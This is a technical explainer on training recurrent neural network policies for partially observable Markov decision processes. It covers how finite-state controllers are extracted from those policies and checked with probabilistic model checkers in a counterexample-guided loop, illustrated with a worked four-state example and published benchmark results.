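# Training a recurrent policy and verifying its extracted controller in a loop

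## Policies with memory, finite-state controllers and the loop between them

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models an agent that makes a sequence of decisions without seeing the full state of its surroundings. For example, a robot with a short-range sensor may get the same reading in two corridors and be able to tell them apart only by remembering how it got there. Recurrent neural networks, which carry an internal state from one time step to the next, supply this memory and often perform well, but it is very hard to prove anything about them. An engineer who needs the robot to reach the exit with probability at least 0.9 can run the network many times and count the successes, but this only estimates the probability.

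Since 2019, some researchers have tried to get a proof by checking a small finite machine that imitates the network. They train the network, build the machine from it, and check the machine exactly against the requirement. If the check fails, they either build a larger machine or train the network further. *Task-Aware Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Carr, Jansen and Topcu, 2021) gives the fullest account of the original loop.

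### States that look alike

A POMDP consists of a finite set $S$ of states, a finite set $A$ of actions, transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s, a)$, a finite set $Z$ of observations, and a function $O$ that assigns an observation to each state. At every step the agent picks an action, the state changes at random to some $s'$ according to $T$, and the agent receives $O(s')$ instead of $s'$. This definition also covers noisy sensors, because a standard reduction moves the noise into the state with a polynomial increase in the size of the model. Removing the observation function gives the underlying Markov decision process (MDP), in which the agent sees the state.

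A four-state example, modeled on one by Carr and colleagues, shows the difficulty. The agent starts in $u$, and the run ends in either the goal $g$ or the failure state $f$.

| State | What the agent sees | "up" leads to | "down" leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ | blue | $v$ | $f$ |
| $v$ | blue | $f$ | $g$ |

The requirement is to reach $g$ with probability at least 0.9. An agent that sees the state can simply go up in $u$ and down in $v$, but one that sees only "blue" has to know whether this is the first blue or the second.

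Such an agent can base its actions only on its observation history, the sequence of observations and actions so far. In the example, the history is (blue) at first and (blue, up, blue) after one step up. A policy maps each history to a probability distribution over actions. If two paths through the states produce the same history, the policy must give them the same distribution, because the agent can't tell them apart. A memoryless policy depends only on the latest observation.

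The classical way to handle histories is to compress each one into a belief, a probability distribution over the states the agent might be in. After (blue, up, blue), the belief assigns probability 1 to $v$. Beliefs contain enough information for acting well, but they scale poorly. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) point out in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* that one belief update takes time quadratic in the number of states, and that the number of possible beliefs grows exponentially with the length of the run. In the 2021 experiments, PRISM-POMDP, a tool that approximates the space of beliefs, ran out of memory on a model with only 2,725 states, a five-by-five grid with one moving obstacle.

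### Real-valued memory and finite memory

A policy network is a recurrent neural network used as a policy. Its first component computes the next hidden state from the current hidden state $h$, a vector of real numbers, together with the last action and the new observation. Its second component maps the hidden state to a distribution over actions. The network stores only a summary of the history, and the content of that summary is learned in training rather than specified in advance. Carr and colleagues use a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a common recurrent design.

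Because $h$ ranges over real vectors, the network has infinitely many possible memory states, which makes exact evaluation hard. The success probability of a policy network is well defined, but Hudák and colleagues note that computing it in closed form is intractable in general, so it is usually estimated by simulation.

A finite-state controller, from here on simply a controller, does the same job with a finite memory. It consists of

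- a finite set $N$ of memory nodes, one of which is the initial node;
- an action rule $\alpha$, which maps the current node and observation to a distribution over actions;
- a memory update $\delta$, which maps the current node, the observation and the chosen action to the next node, or to a distribution over next nodes.

Definitions differ slightly. Hudák and colleagues, for example, let the update depend on the node and the observation but not the action. A controller with a single node is a memoryless policy because its memory cannot change.

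Extraction builds a controller whose choices imitate those of the policy network. In the 2021 version, a discretising layer inside the network performs most of the extraction.

### What remains is a Markov chain

Put a controller in charge of a POMDP and there are no choices left, only chance. The result is the induced Markov chain. Its states are pairs $\langle s, n\rangle$ of a POMDP state and a memory node, and if the memory update ignores the action, its transition probabilities are

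$$P(\langle s', n'\rangle \mid \langle s, n\rangle) = \delta(n' \mid n, z)\sum_{a \in A} \alpha(a \mid n, z)\, T(s' \mid s, a), \qquad z = O(s).$$

If the update does depend on the action, the factor $\delta$ moves inside the sum. Either way, the chain has at most $|S| \cdot |N|$ states. Partial observability also no longer matters for the analysis, because whoever analyses the chain can see $s$, even though the agent still cannot.

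In the example, take a controller with one memory node that chooses "up" on blue with probability $p$ and "down" with probability $1-p$. Write $x_u$ and $x_v$ for the probabilities of eventually reaching $g$ from $u$ and from $v$. Reading off the transitions gives two equations:

$$x_v = 1 - p, \qquad x_u = p \cdot x_v = p(1-p).$$

The success probability from the start is therefore $p(1-p)$. It is 0 for a controller that always goes up or always goes down, and randomising raises it to at most $1/4$, at $p = 1/2$. The agent has a choice only when it observes blue, so varying $p$ covers every one-node controller, and no memoryless policy comes close to 0.9.

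Suppose the controller has two nodes. In node 0 it goes up and switches to node 1, where it goes down. The chain runs from $\langle u, 0\rangle$ to $\langle v, 1\rangle$ to the goal, so the success probability is 1, compared with at most 1/4 with one node.

### Saying what the agent must do

The specification is the formal requirement. The simplest kind bounds a reachability probability, as in the example, where the agent must reach $g$ with probability at least 0.9. A second kind bounds an expected cost, such as the expected number of steps before the agent arrives. The third and most general kind bounds the probability that a whole run satisfies a formula of linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for describing how events follow each other in time. LTL formulas combine labels that are true or false in a state, such as "obstacle" or "goal", using "and", "not" and the temporal operators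 "next", "always", "eventually" and "until". One benchmark task in the 2021 paper requires the agent to avoid collisions until it reaches the goal. Another requires it to keep returning to each of two places forever without ever hitting an obstacle. Carr and colleagues argue that the usual reward signals of machine learning cannot express tasks of this kind, which is a large part of why they use temporal logic.

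For a reachability probability, checking an induced Markov chain means solving a system of linear equations with one unknown per state, as above with $x_u$ and $x_v$. Expected costs work in much the same way. For an LTL formula, the checker first translates the formula into an automaton, a finite machine that reads the labels along a run and tracks the run's progress through the formula. It then runs the chain and the automaton in step, which yields a larger Markov chain. With probability 1, a random walk through a finite Markov chain eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves, and it visits every state in that set again and again. Whether the formula holds depends on which of these sets the walk enters, so the probability that it holds is again a reachability probability, found by solving linear equations, as described in *Probabilistic Strategy Logic with Degrees of Observability*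 (2024). Probabilistic model checkers such as PRISM and Storm automate these steps.

The check is usually said to take polynomial time, which means polynomial in the size of the chain. The kind of automaton that Carr and colleagues use can be doubly exponential in the size of the formula, although *Linear-Time Model Checking Branching Processes* (2021) cites methods that check LTL on Markov chains in polynomial space. The distinction matters little in the work on this loop, because the formulas have a handful of operators while the models can reach millions of states.

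### Checking is easy, finding is not

For the task of finding a good policy, by contrast, Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) proved in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* that no algorithm can decide, for every planning problem of this type, whether some plan succeeds with probability above a given threshold. The same holds for infinite-horizon POMDPs, whether the objective is a discounted reward, a total reward, a long-run average or the avoidance of certain states. The corresponding approximation problems are also undecidable.

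The result comes from asking whether a probabilistic finite automaton accepts any word with probability above a cutoff. Such an automaton reads a word symbol by symbol, moves between states at random as it reads, and accepts the word with some probability. If the symbols are actions and all states look the same, a word is the plan of an agent that sees nothing. Rote shows in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness Is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton* that the question is undecidable even for one fixed automaton with seven states, where only the starting distribution varies. So the obstacle exists even in small models, because plans have no maximum length and no method can tell in every case when to stop looking for a longer one.

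Restricting the problem makes it decidable, but still computationally hard. *Counterexample-Guided Strategy Improvement for POMDPs Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2019) lists the known results: finding an optimal policy is PSPACE-complete with a finite horizon and limited memory, still NP-hard among memoryless policies, and EXPTIME-complete for LTL specifications with limited memory. In practice, all three results limit exact methods to small instances.

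A neural network can therefore produce the candidate policy, which needs no guarantee at that stage, as long as the check that follows is rigorous. On the five-by-five grid, the whole 2021 procedure took 312 seconds, of which training and retraining took 206, extracting the controllers and combining them with the model took 80, and verifying the Markov chains took 2.2. Even polynomial-time verification can be too slow on larger models. On a forty-by-forty grid the procedure ran out of time, mainly because building the induced chain and checking it took too long.

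One could verify the network directly instead of extracting a controller, but this is computationally hard. One approach unrolls the recurrent network into a feedforward network with a copy of the recurrent layer for each time step, then passes it to a solver. This fixes the length of the run in advance, and the computation grows exponentially with that length. In *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari and Marchesini (2026) prove a more basic obstacle. Computing exactly what proportion of the reachable hidden states leads the network to an undesired action is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. They instead estimate this proportion by sampling hidden states, with statistical bounds on the error.

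They also doubt extraction, because they think the discretisation scales exponentially with the dimension of the hidden state and so suits only small networks. The concern about scale is fair, but the exponent in the 2021 method is the width of the added layer, which the user chooses, and only the memory values that occur in simulated runs become nodes. The sampling approach estimates how often the network misbehaves at a given observation, whereas checking the induced chain gives the exact probability that a controller meets a requirement over the whole run.

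### Once around the loop

The 2021 procedure starts from a POMDP, a specification, an initial policy network, a cap on the controller's memory, and a threshold explained below. The initial network is trained by imitation. A model checker computes a policy for the underlying MDP, as if the agent could see the state. This full-information teacher acts in the model, and the procedure records only what the agent would have observed and which actions the teacher took. In the example, the record is (blue, up, blue, down, $g$). The network learns to predict each of the teacher's actions from the preceding history.

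The next steps are to extract a finite-state controller from the network and check the Markov chain that the controller induces. If the chain meets the specification, the loop ends and returns the controller. The proof applies only to the controller, not to the network it was extracted from.

If the check fails, the solution to the linear equations can be used to find where the controller falls short, because it gives the success probability from every pair of state and memory node, not just from the start. A pair is critical if the controller meets the requirement from it with too low a probability, and the set of critical pairs serves as the counterexample.

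The procedure then chooses between two repairs. Controller refinement extracts again from the same network with more memory nodes. Retraining generates new training sequences that start from the critical states and trains the network further on them. Carr and colleagues base the choice on the average entropy of the controller's action distributions at the critical pairs, which ranges from 0 (always the same action) to 1 (all actions equally likely). They reason that entropy above a threshold suggests the network is extrapolating beyond its training data, so they retrain it with more. Entropy below the threshold suggests that the network has learned a definite behavior that the controller has too few nodes to reproduce, so they add nodes. Once the controller reaches the memory cap, only retraining is possible.

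Suppose the first controller extracted in the running example has one node and always chooses "up". The check returns a success probability of 0, and both $\langle u, 0\rangle$ and $\langle v, 0\rangle$ are critical. The controller is deterministic, so the entropy is 0 and the procedure adds a node. If the network has learned to go up first and then down, the next controller can represent this, the check returns 1, and the loop ends.

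The method is sound, meaning that any controller it accepts satisfies the specification on the given model. It is not complete, because the problem is undecidable and the loop may never find a satisfying controller even if one exists. Carr and colleagues therefore cap the number of rounds. In their experiments they always ran ten rounds, even if a controller had already passed, and reported the highest probability they reached.

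Carr and colleagues developed the loop over three papers. In 2019 they wrote the memory update by hand, for instance with a rule that moves to a new node whenever an observation repeats. The network learned only which action to take for each observation and node. When a check failed, they made local improvements at the critical states and then retrained the network. In 2020, *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* replaced the handwritten memory with automatic extraction and introduced the choice between adding memory nodes and training further when a check fails. Extraction helped most where the memory was hard to design by intuition. In the largest maze of the comparison, the handwritten design needed about 100 steps on average to reach the goal with 11 nodes, while the extracted controller needed 23 steps with 5 nodes. In the smallest maze, the handwritten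 design was marginally better. The 2021 journal version kept both ways of responding to a failed check, added the option of combining the model with the formula's automaton before generating any training data, and studied how much each extra memory node contributes.

Lexpop, the 2026 system of Hudák and colleagues, keeps the sequence of training, extraction and verification but drops the full-information teacher. Its network learns by reinforcement learning in a fast simulator of the model. For a single POMDP, Lexpop goes through the sequence once, with no feedback. It uses a loop for hidden-model POMDPs, which are finite sets of POMDPs with the same states, observations and actions, where one policy has to do well on the worst member of the set. Verification identifies the POMDP on which the controller does worst, and the next round of training includes that POMDP.

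## Extracting a controller from the network

Extraction has to get both the controller's action rule and its memory update from the policy network. The action rule is easier. Once a memory node stands for a definite hidden state, feeding the network an observation in that state gives its distribution over actions. The memory update is harder because the network moves among infinitely many hidden states while the controller has only a few nodes, so many histories have to share a node.

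In the running example, a controller that uses the same memory state for the histories (blue) and (blue, up, blue) succeeds with probability at most 1/4, however good the network is. Extraction methods differ mainly in how they decide which histories to give separate memory states.

### Memory written by hand

In 2019, Carr and colleagues had the engineer write the memory update rule before training. If the rule changes the memory node when an observation repeats, the controller can distinguish the first blue observation from the second, provided the node changes before the agent acts on the second.

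Carr and colleagues then built the memory into the model. Each state of the enlarged POMDP is a pair of an original state and a memory node, and each training sequence records the current node next to the observation. They could then extract the controller by querying the network once for every combination of observation and node and copying the outputs into the action rule. Repeated queries can give different outputs. They used the first, but mention that one could average several.

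When an engineer writes the memory update by hand, the network contributes nothing to it, so a bad guess by the engineer stays in the controller however long the network trains. In one benchmark, a 25-by-25 grid where the agent learns its position only when it reaches the goal, a handwritten memory with 24 nodes needed 531 steps on average. The automatically extracted controller in *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* had 16 nodes and needed 35 steps.

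### Rounding the hidden state

That result relies on an automatic method called quantized bottleneck insertion. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) developed it in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* to explain what recurrent policies remember, rather than to support model checking.

The method adds an autoencoder to the policy network. An autoencoder is a pair of networks: an encoder $E$ that compresses a vector and a decoder $D$ that tries to rebuild the original from the compressed version. Here the encoder turns the hidden state $h$ into $B$ numbers between $-1$ and $1$, and each number is rounded to $-1$, $0$ or $1$ before decoding:

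$$b(h) = D(\mathrm{round}(E(h))).$$

The rounded vector is a code for the hidden state. With $B$ units and three values per unit, there are at most $3^B$ codes, and every code that occurs becomes a memory node.

A small change in the encoder's output usually leaves the rounded value unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and the encoder can't learn from it. Koul and colleagues therefore use a straight-through estimator, which rounds when computing the output but ignores the rounding when computing the gradient. They also replace the usual output function, tanh, because it is steep around zero and units seldom settle on the middle value. They use $\phi(x) = 1.5\tanh(x) + 0.5\tanh(-3x)$ instead, which is flat at zero.

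The whole procedure goes as follows:

1. Run the trained policy network and record its hidden states.
2. Train the autoencoder to reproduce them.
3. Insert the autoencoder into the network, so that the memory passes through a code at every step.
4. If performance drops, fine-tune the modified network to match the original's action distributions.
5. Run the modified network and record each code, the action taken, the next observation and the next code.
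6. Collect these transitions in a table, which becomes the memory update.

For step 4, Koul and colleagues found that matching the full action distribution was much more stable than matching only the chosen action. *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2020) points out that none of the steps depends on how the original network was trained, so the method works equally well after imitation or reinforcement learning.

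Suppose $B = 1$ in the running example, and the hidden states after (blue) and (blue, up, blue) round to $-1$ and $+1$. The recorded runs then contain a step from code $-1$ to code $+1$ with the action "up" and the observation "blue", and this step becomes an entry in the table. To get the action rule, Carr and colleagues query the network's output layer for every node and observation. If the network has learned the task, the layer outputs "up" at $-1$ and "down" at $+1$, and the two-node controller is complete.

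A policy can need very few codes. Koul and colleagues got a perfect policy for the Atari game Pong with 3 memory states and 10 observations, partly because their last step merges states that behave identically. Atari observations are images, so they used a second autoencoder to round those too. Carr and colleagues don't need one, because a POMDP here has finitely many observations. Koul and colleagues' machines also attach the action to the memory state alone, whereas a controller can choose different actions in the same node for different observations, so node counts from the two lines of work aren't directly comparable.

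Small rounding errors can add up. Koul and colleagues also tried the method on synthetic tasks for which they knew the best policy. In most cases the network played perfectly as soon as they inserted the autoencoders, with no fine-tuning. The exception was a task that requires both counting steps and watching for clues. With four units in each autoencoder, accuracy on that task stayed at 98% even after fine-tuning, although inserting either autoencoder alone gave perfect play.

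The table contains only transitions that came up in the simulated runs, so unvisited combinations leave empty entries, which have to be filled if the induced Markov chain can reach them. Each code also stands for many hidden states, so the same code, action and observation can lead to different next codes. Carr and colleagues use a deterministic update anyway. They mention that sampling each transition many times would yield a random update, but they judge the extra sampling not worthwhile because additional memory soon stops helping.

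The 2021 paper uses the symbol $B$ inconsistently. Its account of extraction gives $3^B$ as the bound on the number of nodes, but elsewhere it uses $B$ for the number of nodes itself, for instance when it caps the memory at $B = 8$. That cap could mean 8 nodes or up to 6,561. The 2020 paper more clearly defines $B$ as a number of neurons, which determines a bound on the number of nodes. The controllers in its results table have between 2 and 16 nodes, so either most codes never occurred or $B$ was small. The distinction matters for the loop because controller refinement raises $B$ by one, which triples the number of available codes but may add several nodes to the next controller or none.

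Hudák and colleagues name three faults in quantization. Rounding each unit separately makes the number of possible nodes grow exponentially. The method also does not support random memory updates. Finally, the straight-through estimator gives biased gradients because it differentiates a different function from the one the network computes.

The estimator is biased, although Koul and colleagues found it quite effective in practice. The 2020 controllers were small, so exponential growth is a worst case, but it still means the user can't choose the number of nodes. Random updates could be added after training by counting transitions, as Carr and colleagues suggest, but the network would still have learned to imitate the policy with a deterministic memory. How much these faults matter is unknown, because Hudák and colleagues could not run the 2021 method to compare it with their own.

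### Merging histories with similar futures

Lexpop, the system of Hudák and colleagues, treats the policy network as a black box. It builds the controller from a record of the network's observations and actions, without using its hidden states. To collect this record, they run the network for 4,001 steps in each of 256 parallel simulations, just over a million steps in total.

One of Lexpop's two extraction methods is Alergia, an existing algorithm for learning probabilistic automata from samples. It first arranges the recorded runs in a prefix tree. Runs share a path from the root until they first differ, so each node represents one history. Each node also stores counts of what the network did next.

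The tree is far too large to serve as a controller, so Alergia merges nodes. It compares the recorded action choices after two histories, then after every continuation that both histories share. If it finds no statistically significant difference, it merges their nodes. When no merges remain, it estimates the action and update probabilities from the pooled counts.

Suppose the record contains 100 runs of the running example. On the first blue, the network goes up 95 times and down 5 times. In the 95 runs that reach the second blue, it goes down 90 times and up 5 times. These proportions are so different that any reasonable test would keep the two histories apart. With only two runs, the test would have too little data to detect a difference, and Alergia would merge the histories. The method is therefore most likely to lose distinctions that matter only after rare histories, which is a problem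 if those histories are the dangerous ones.

For this test, earlier versions of Alergia used Hoeffding bounds, a general-purpose limit on how far a sample average strays from the true one. Hudák and colleagues use chi-squared tests, which separate nodes better but yield slightly larger controllers that take longer to verify. The user has little control over the size, since it depends mainly on the data. In the worst case the researchers observed, verification took six times as long with Alergia's controller as with the one from their other method.

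If the network behaves like some finite controller, Alergia is guaranteed to converge to a controller with the same structure, given unlimited data. But a network with real-valued memory may not behave like any finite controller. For example, it might keep a count that grows without limit. This guarantee doesn't cover such a network, and even where it applies, it doesn't bound the error after a million steps.

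### Imitating the network with a chosen number of nodes

In their own method, Hudák and colleagues train a second network, a self-interpretable Gumbel-softmax network (SIG), to imitate the first. The SIG's memory has a fixed number of nodes from the start.

At each step, the second network receives the current node and an observation. It computes a distribution over actions and a score $p_i$ for each possible next node $i$. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the controller will later draw its next node from them. Like rounding, drawing a node during training gives no useful gradient, because a small change in a score usually leads to the same node.

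The Gumbel-softmax technique replaces the draw with a smooth approximation. It adds an independent random number $g_i$, taken from a standard Gumbel distribution, to each score. The node with the highest total then has exactly the probability that softmax assigned to it, so picking the highest total is just another way to make the draw. Training uses a softened version of this choice:

$$y = \mathrm{Softmax}\big((p + g)/\tau\big).$$

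The temperature $\tau$ controls how close $y$ comes to a definite choice. Suppose two nodes have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, so their scores are $\log 0.8 \approx -0.22$ and $\log 0.2 \approx -1.61$. Adding the random numbers 0.1 and 0.9 gives totals of about $-0.12$ and $-0.71$. At $\tau = 1$ the result is roughly $(0.64, 0.36)$, a blend of both nodes. At $\tau = 0.1$ it is $(0.997, 0.003)$, almost a definite choice of the first node. Hudák and colleagues lower the temperature gradually during training. Training uses the gradients to adjust the second network's scores so that its actions match the recorded ones.

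To build the controller, they feed every combination of node and observation to the trained network and store the two distributions it returns, one over actions and one over next nodes. They then delete the nodes that the controller can never reach. Unlike the table from the quantization method, the result has no gaps, but the imitating network extrapolates the entries for combinations missing from the record.

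This design addresses all three criticisms of quantization. The user sets the maximum number of nodes directly, memory updates can be random, and training no longer uses the straight-through estimator. But the design introduces its own approximation, because the imitating network trains on blends of nodes while the controller is always in exactly one. This mismatch shrinks as the temperature falls. Unlike Alergia, the method has no convergence guarantee.

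In two studies, letting the network learn with unrestricted memory and restricting it afterwards worked better than training with a finite memory from the start, which would have made extraction unnecessary. Hudák and colleagues found that discrete memory interfered with exploration and made learning much slower. Koul and colleagues could not train good quantized policies from scratch on Atari games.

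### Refining when the copy disagrees with the original

None of these methods, run once, searches for histories on which the controller and the network differ. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017), from outside the policy literature, presents an extraction method that does. It takes a recurrent network that reads a string of symbols and accepts or rejects it, and extracts a finite automaton meant to accept the same strings.

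Weiss and colleagues use L*, a classical algorithm that learns an automaton by putting two types of query to a teacher. A membership query tests whether a string is accepted, and the network can answer it by reading the string. An equivalence query tests whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if not, requires a string that it misclassifies. Answering equivalence queries exactly is probably intractable for a recurrent network, so they approximate the answer.

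To check a proposed automaton against the network, the method divides the network's hidden states into regions and treats each region as one state of a second, rougher automaton. It starts with a single region. It explores the two automata side by side until they classify some string differently, then runs the network on that string. If the network's result differs from the proposed automaton's, the string goes back to L* as a counterexample. Otherwise the regions are too coarse, and the method splits one of them in two. The process ends when the two automata agree or time runs out. For some networks it can take very long and produce automata with more than 30,000 states.

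Every counterexample found this way is genuine, because the network's output confirms it. Agreement between the two automata doesn't prove that either matches the network, since both may differ from it on a string that neither exploration reached.

Weiss and colleagues use "counterexample" for a string on which the automaton and the network differ, whereas in the training loop Carr and colleagues use it for the set of critical pairs, where the controller falls short of the requirement. Either kind can exist without the other. In the running example, if the network always goes up, a one-node controller that always goes up copies it perfectly, but the success probability is 0. A controller can also differ from its network on many histories and still satisfy the specification.

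The 2021 loop treats low entropy at the critical pairs as a sign that the controller needs more memory, but doesn't test whether the controller has diverged from the network. Low entropy is only indirect evidence of divergence, whereas querying the network would show it directly. Applying the method of Weiss and colleagues to policies would take some work, because their automata only accept or reject and, as Koul and colleagues point out, a policy needs a machine that outputs actions.

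### How much is lost in extraction

Fidelity is how closely a controller reproduces the policy network it came from. One can measure it by comparing the controller's distribution over actions with the network's after the histories that the network encounters. One can also compare their values, meaning the success probability or expected reward that each achieves.

A controller's agreement with the network may not reflect its value. Suppose a run has 100 steps and a single junction where a wrong turn is fatal. A controller that agrees with the network everywhere except at the junction has 99% agreement, but its value falls from 1 to 0. In a different model, two routes to the goal might be equally good. A controller that always takes the route the network doesn't take rarely agrees with the network but loses no value.

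Extraction by imitation optimises the controller's agreement with the network, which can be measured from the recorded data, but the loop needs a controller with a high value. The 2021 results of Carr and colleagues give the values of the controllers but not of the networks behind them, so we can't tell how much value was lost in extraction. Hudák and colleagues report both. In the table below, higher values are better, and the number of memory nodes is in brackets. The values for intercept, evade and drone are success probabilities, and the others are expected rewards, with costs counted as negative.

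| Model | Policy network (estimated) | Alergia controller | SIG controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| maze-10 | 8.86 | 8.52 (20) | 8.54 (3) |
| rocks-16 | −48.17 | −51.49 (6) | −48.70 (3) |
| network-3-8-20 | −7.36 | −8.07 (5) | −7.70 (3) |
| network-5-10-8 | −12.56 | −13.76 (11) | −12.71 (3) |
| intercept-16 | 1.00 | 0.98 (6) | 0.99 (3) |
| evade-n17 | 0.85 | 0.85 (4) | 0.84 (3) |
| drone-2-8-1 | 0.61 | 0.58 (5) | 0.58 (3) |

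Each value is the average of the middle half of ten training runs, and the sizes are averages too. SIG's size is 3 throughout because Hudák and colleagues set the limit at 3.

On network-5-10-8, Alergia's controller is almost 10% worse than the network, while SIG's is about 1% worse with fewer than a third as many nodes. SIG is also clearly better on rocks-16 and network-3-8-20. Only Alergia has a convergence guarantee, but the guarantee assumes unlimited data, so it is of little use for predicting results from a million steps. Hudák and colleagues note that automata learning tends to struggle when there are many observations and actions.

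On drone-2-8-1, both controllers' success probabilities are 0.03 below the network's, a drop of about 5%. On evade-n17 there is hardly any loss, and SIG's drop of 0.01 is smaller than the variation between training runs. Evade may be an easy case for extraction. It has about 314,000 states and 158,000 observations, so an observation matches only about two states on average, and memory can't help much. In drone-2-8-1, an observation matches almost 600 states on average.

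The gaps are approximate because the networks' values are estimates, usually from more than two thousand simulated episodes. Hudák and colleagues cut simulations off after about 600 steps and count the unfinished ones as failures, which can make a network look slightly worse than it is and the loss from extraction look slightly smaller. Some actions are also unavailable in some states. In evaluation, the simulator replaced a forbidden choice with a random permitted one, but for the extraction data Hudák and colleagues removed the forbidden actions from the network's distribution. They say this slightly affected performance, so part of the gap may come from the data rather than the extraction algorithm.

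Losses can be larger for hidden-model POMDPs, where the policy has to handle many models at once and its memory has more to track. On avoid-large, a set of 7,056 POMDPs, the gap between network and controller widened as the network improved. To find out why, Hudák and colleagues removed the layers that force the SIG network's memory into nodes. This left a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a standard recurrent design, which passed its real-valued hidden state from step to step without restriction. The GRU matched the original policy network's performance on the training POMDPs, and they conclude that the gap comes from the limit on memory, not from the training process.

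The test shows that the recorded data contained enough information to imitate the network well. It's less clear that the controller simply had too few nodes. Removing the layers lifted the limit of 10 nodes, but it also removed discrete memory, along with the random draws and falling temperature that go with it. A controller with 50 nodes might close the gap, or discrete memory might just be harder to train. Repeating the extraction with a higher limit would help to distinguish these explanations, but the Markov chain to verify would be larger.

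## Checking the controller and choosing what to repair

To check the induced Markov chain, a model checker such as PRISM or Storm starts from the initial state and the initial memory node and lists every pair $\langle s, n\rangle$ that some run can reach. Each pair gets one unknown, $x_{s,n}$, the probability of eventually reaching the goal from there:

$$x_{s,n} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is a goal state,}\\ 0 & \text{if no run from } \langle s,n\rangle \text{ reaches the goal,}\\ \sum_{s',n'} P(\langle s',n'\rangle \mid \langle s,n\rangle)\, x_{s',n'} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

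For the one-node controller of the running example with $p = 1/2$, the equations give $x_v = 1/2$ and $x_u = 1/4$, below the required 0.9.

The second line of the definition needs a separate search. Suppose the agent could also wait in $u$, and the controller always waited. The third line would then become $x_u = x_u$, which any number satisfies, even though the agent never leaves $u$. The checker therefore starts by searching backwards from the goal and sets the unknown to 0 for every pair the search doesn't reach. This takes linear time and leaves the equations with exactly one solution.

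In the running example one could get the same numbers by listing the runs, but that stops working once runs can loop. Ábrahám, Becker and colleagues (2014), in *Counterexample Generation for Discrete-Time Markov Models*, work through a chain that contains three states with the equations

$$x_a = x_b, \qquad x_b = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 x_c, \qquad x_c = \tfrac14 x_a + \tfrac14 x_b.$$

A run can go round this loop any number of times before it reaches the goal or drops out. Substituting gives $x_a = x_b = 2/3$ and $x_c = 1/3$, which accounts for all the infinitely many runs. For large chains, the tools approximate the solution to a precision the user sets.

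### Why one bad run is not enough

If the requirement is that the agent never enters $f$, a single run into $f$ proves a violation, and an ordinary model checker returns such a run as its counterexample. A bound on a probability tolerates some failures, so a single failing run does not prove a violation. For example, a controller that reaches the goal with probability exactly 0.9 meets a requirement of at least 0.9 but still fails in one run out of ten on average.

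A set of bad runs refutes the bound if their total probability is too high. In the running example, every run ends in $g$ or $f$, so reaching $g$ with probability at least 0.9 is the same as reaching $f$ with probability at most 0.1. With $p = 1/2$, the run from $u$ straight to $f$ has probability 1/2, which is enough to break this bound. If the requirement allowed failure with probability up to 0.6, refuting it would also take the run through $v$ to $f$, which has probability 1/4. Together the two runs have probability 3/4, which exceeds 0.6.

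One can build such a set by listing the bad runs from most to least probable until their total probability exceeds the bound. Ábrahám and colleagues describe how this becomes a shortest-path problem if each transition has length $-\log P$. But the list can be impractically long, and they cite a protocol for electing a leader among computers for which the number of runs needed is doubly exponential in the protocol's parameters.

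*Minimal Counterexamples for Linear-Time Probabilistic Verification* (Wimmer, Jansen and colleagues, 2014) returns a piece of the Markov chain instead of a list of runs. This piece, called a subsystem, contains some of the chain's states, including the initial state, and some of its transitions, with their probabilities unchanged. Runs that leave the subsystem don't count. The subsystem is critical if the probability of reaching a bad state inside it exceeds the bound, and a minimal critical subsystem has as few states as possible. In the running example with $p = 1/2$, the minimal critical subsystem consists of $u$ and $f$ when the bound is 0.1, and also includes $v$ when the bound is 0.6.

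To find one, they write an optimisation problem in which each state has a variable $y_s$, equal to 1 if the subsystem keeps the state and 0 if not, and a variable $q_s$ for the probability of reaching a bad state inside the subsystem:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise}\quad & \textstyle\sum_s y_s - \tfrac12\, q_{\text{init}}\\
\text{subject to}\quad & q_s = y_s \ \text{ for bad states,}\\
& q_s \le y_s \ \text{ and } \ q_s \le \textstyle\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)\, q_{s'} \ \text{ for all others,}\\
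& q_{\text{init}} > \lambda.
\end{aligned}$$

The constraint $q_s \le y_s$ forces the probability to 0 in every state outside the subsystem. The term $-\tfrac12 q_{\text{init}}$ makes the solver choose the subsystem with the highest failure probability among those of equal size, and the factor $\tfrac12$ keeps any gain in probability from outweighing the addition of a state. In one of the paper's examples, a seven-state model reaches the bad state with probability 0.9, above the bound of 0.6, and a three-state subsystem that reaches it with probability 0.7 is enough to show the violation.

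Subsystems like this are good explanations, but they are hard to compute. Funke, Jantsch and Baier proved in *Farkas certificates and minimal witnesses for probabilistic reachability constraints* (2019) that deciding whether a subsystem of a given size exists is NP-complete, even for Markov chains without loops. Their exact computations often timed out. *SWITSS* (2020) presents a tool with both exact and heuristic methods. Heuristics are faster, but Wimmer and colleagues found that earlier heuristics could return subsystems up to a hundred times larger than the minimum.

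### Critical states, decisions and pairs

Once the model checker has established that the controller fails, the training loop needs a set of places to start new training runs and measure the controller's uncertainty. This set doesn't have to be a minimal explanation of the failure, so Carr and colleagues cite the work on critical subsystems but use simpler sets, which they can read off the solved equations. The solution includes the success probability of every pair, so they are right to call their diagnostic information a by-product of model checking. It doesn't include a minimal set of runs or states, so Ábrahám and colleagues are also right to stress that probabilistic counterexamples are not a by-product and need dedicated algorithms. On the five-by-five navigation grid, collecting the critical pairs and running the entropy test took 7 of the 312 seconds.

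In 2019, Carr and colleagues defined critical states and critical decisions for requirements that an undesirable event have probability at most $\lambda$. A state is critical if the probability of the event from that state is greater than a threshold $\lambda'$, which may depend on the state and on $\lambda$. A critical decision is an action that the controller takes with positive probability on some observation and that may lead to a critical state from at least one state with that observation.

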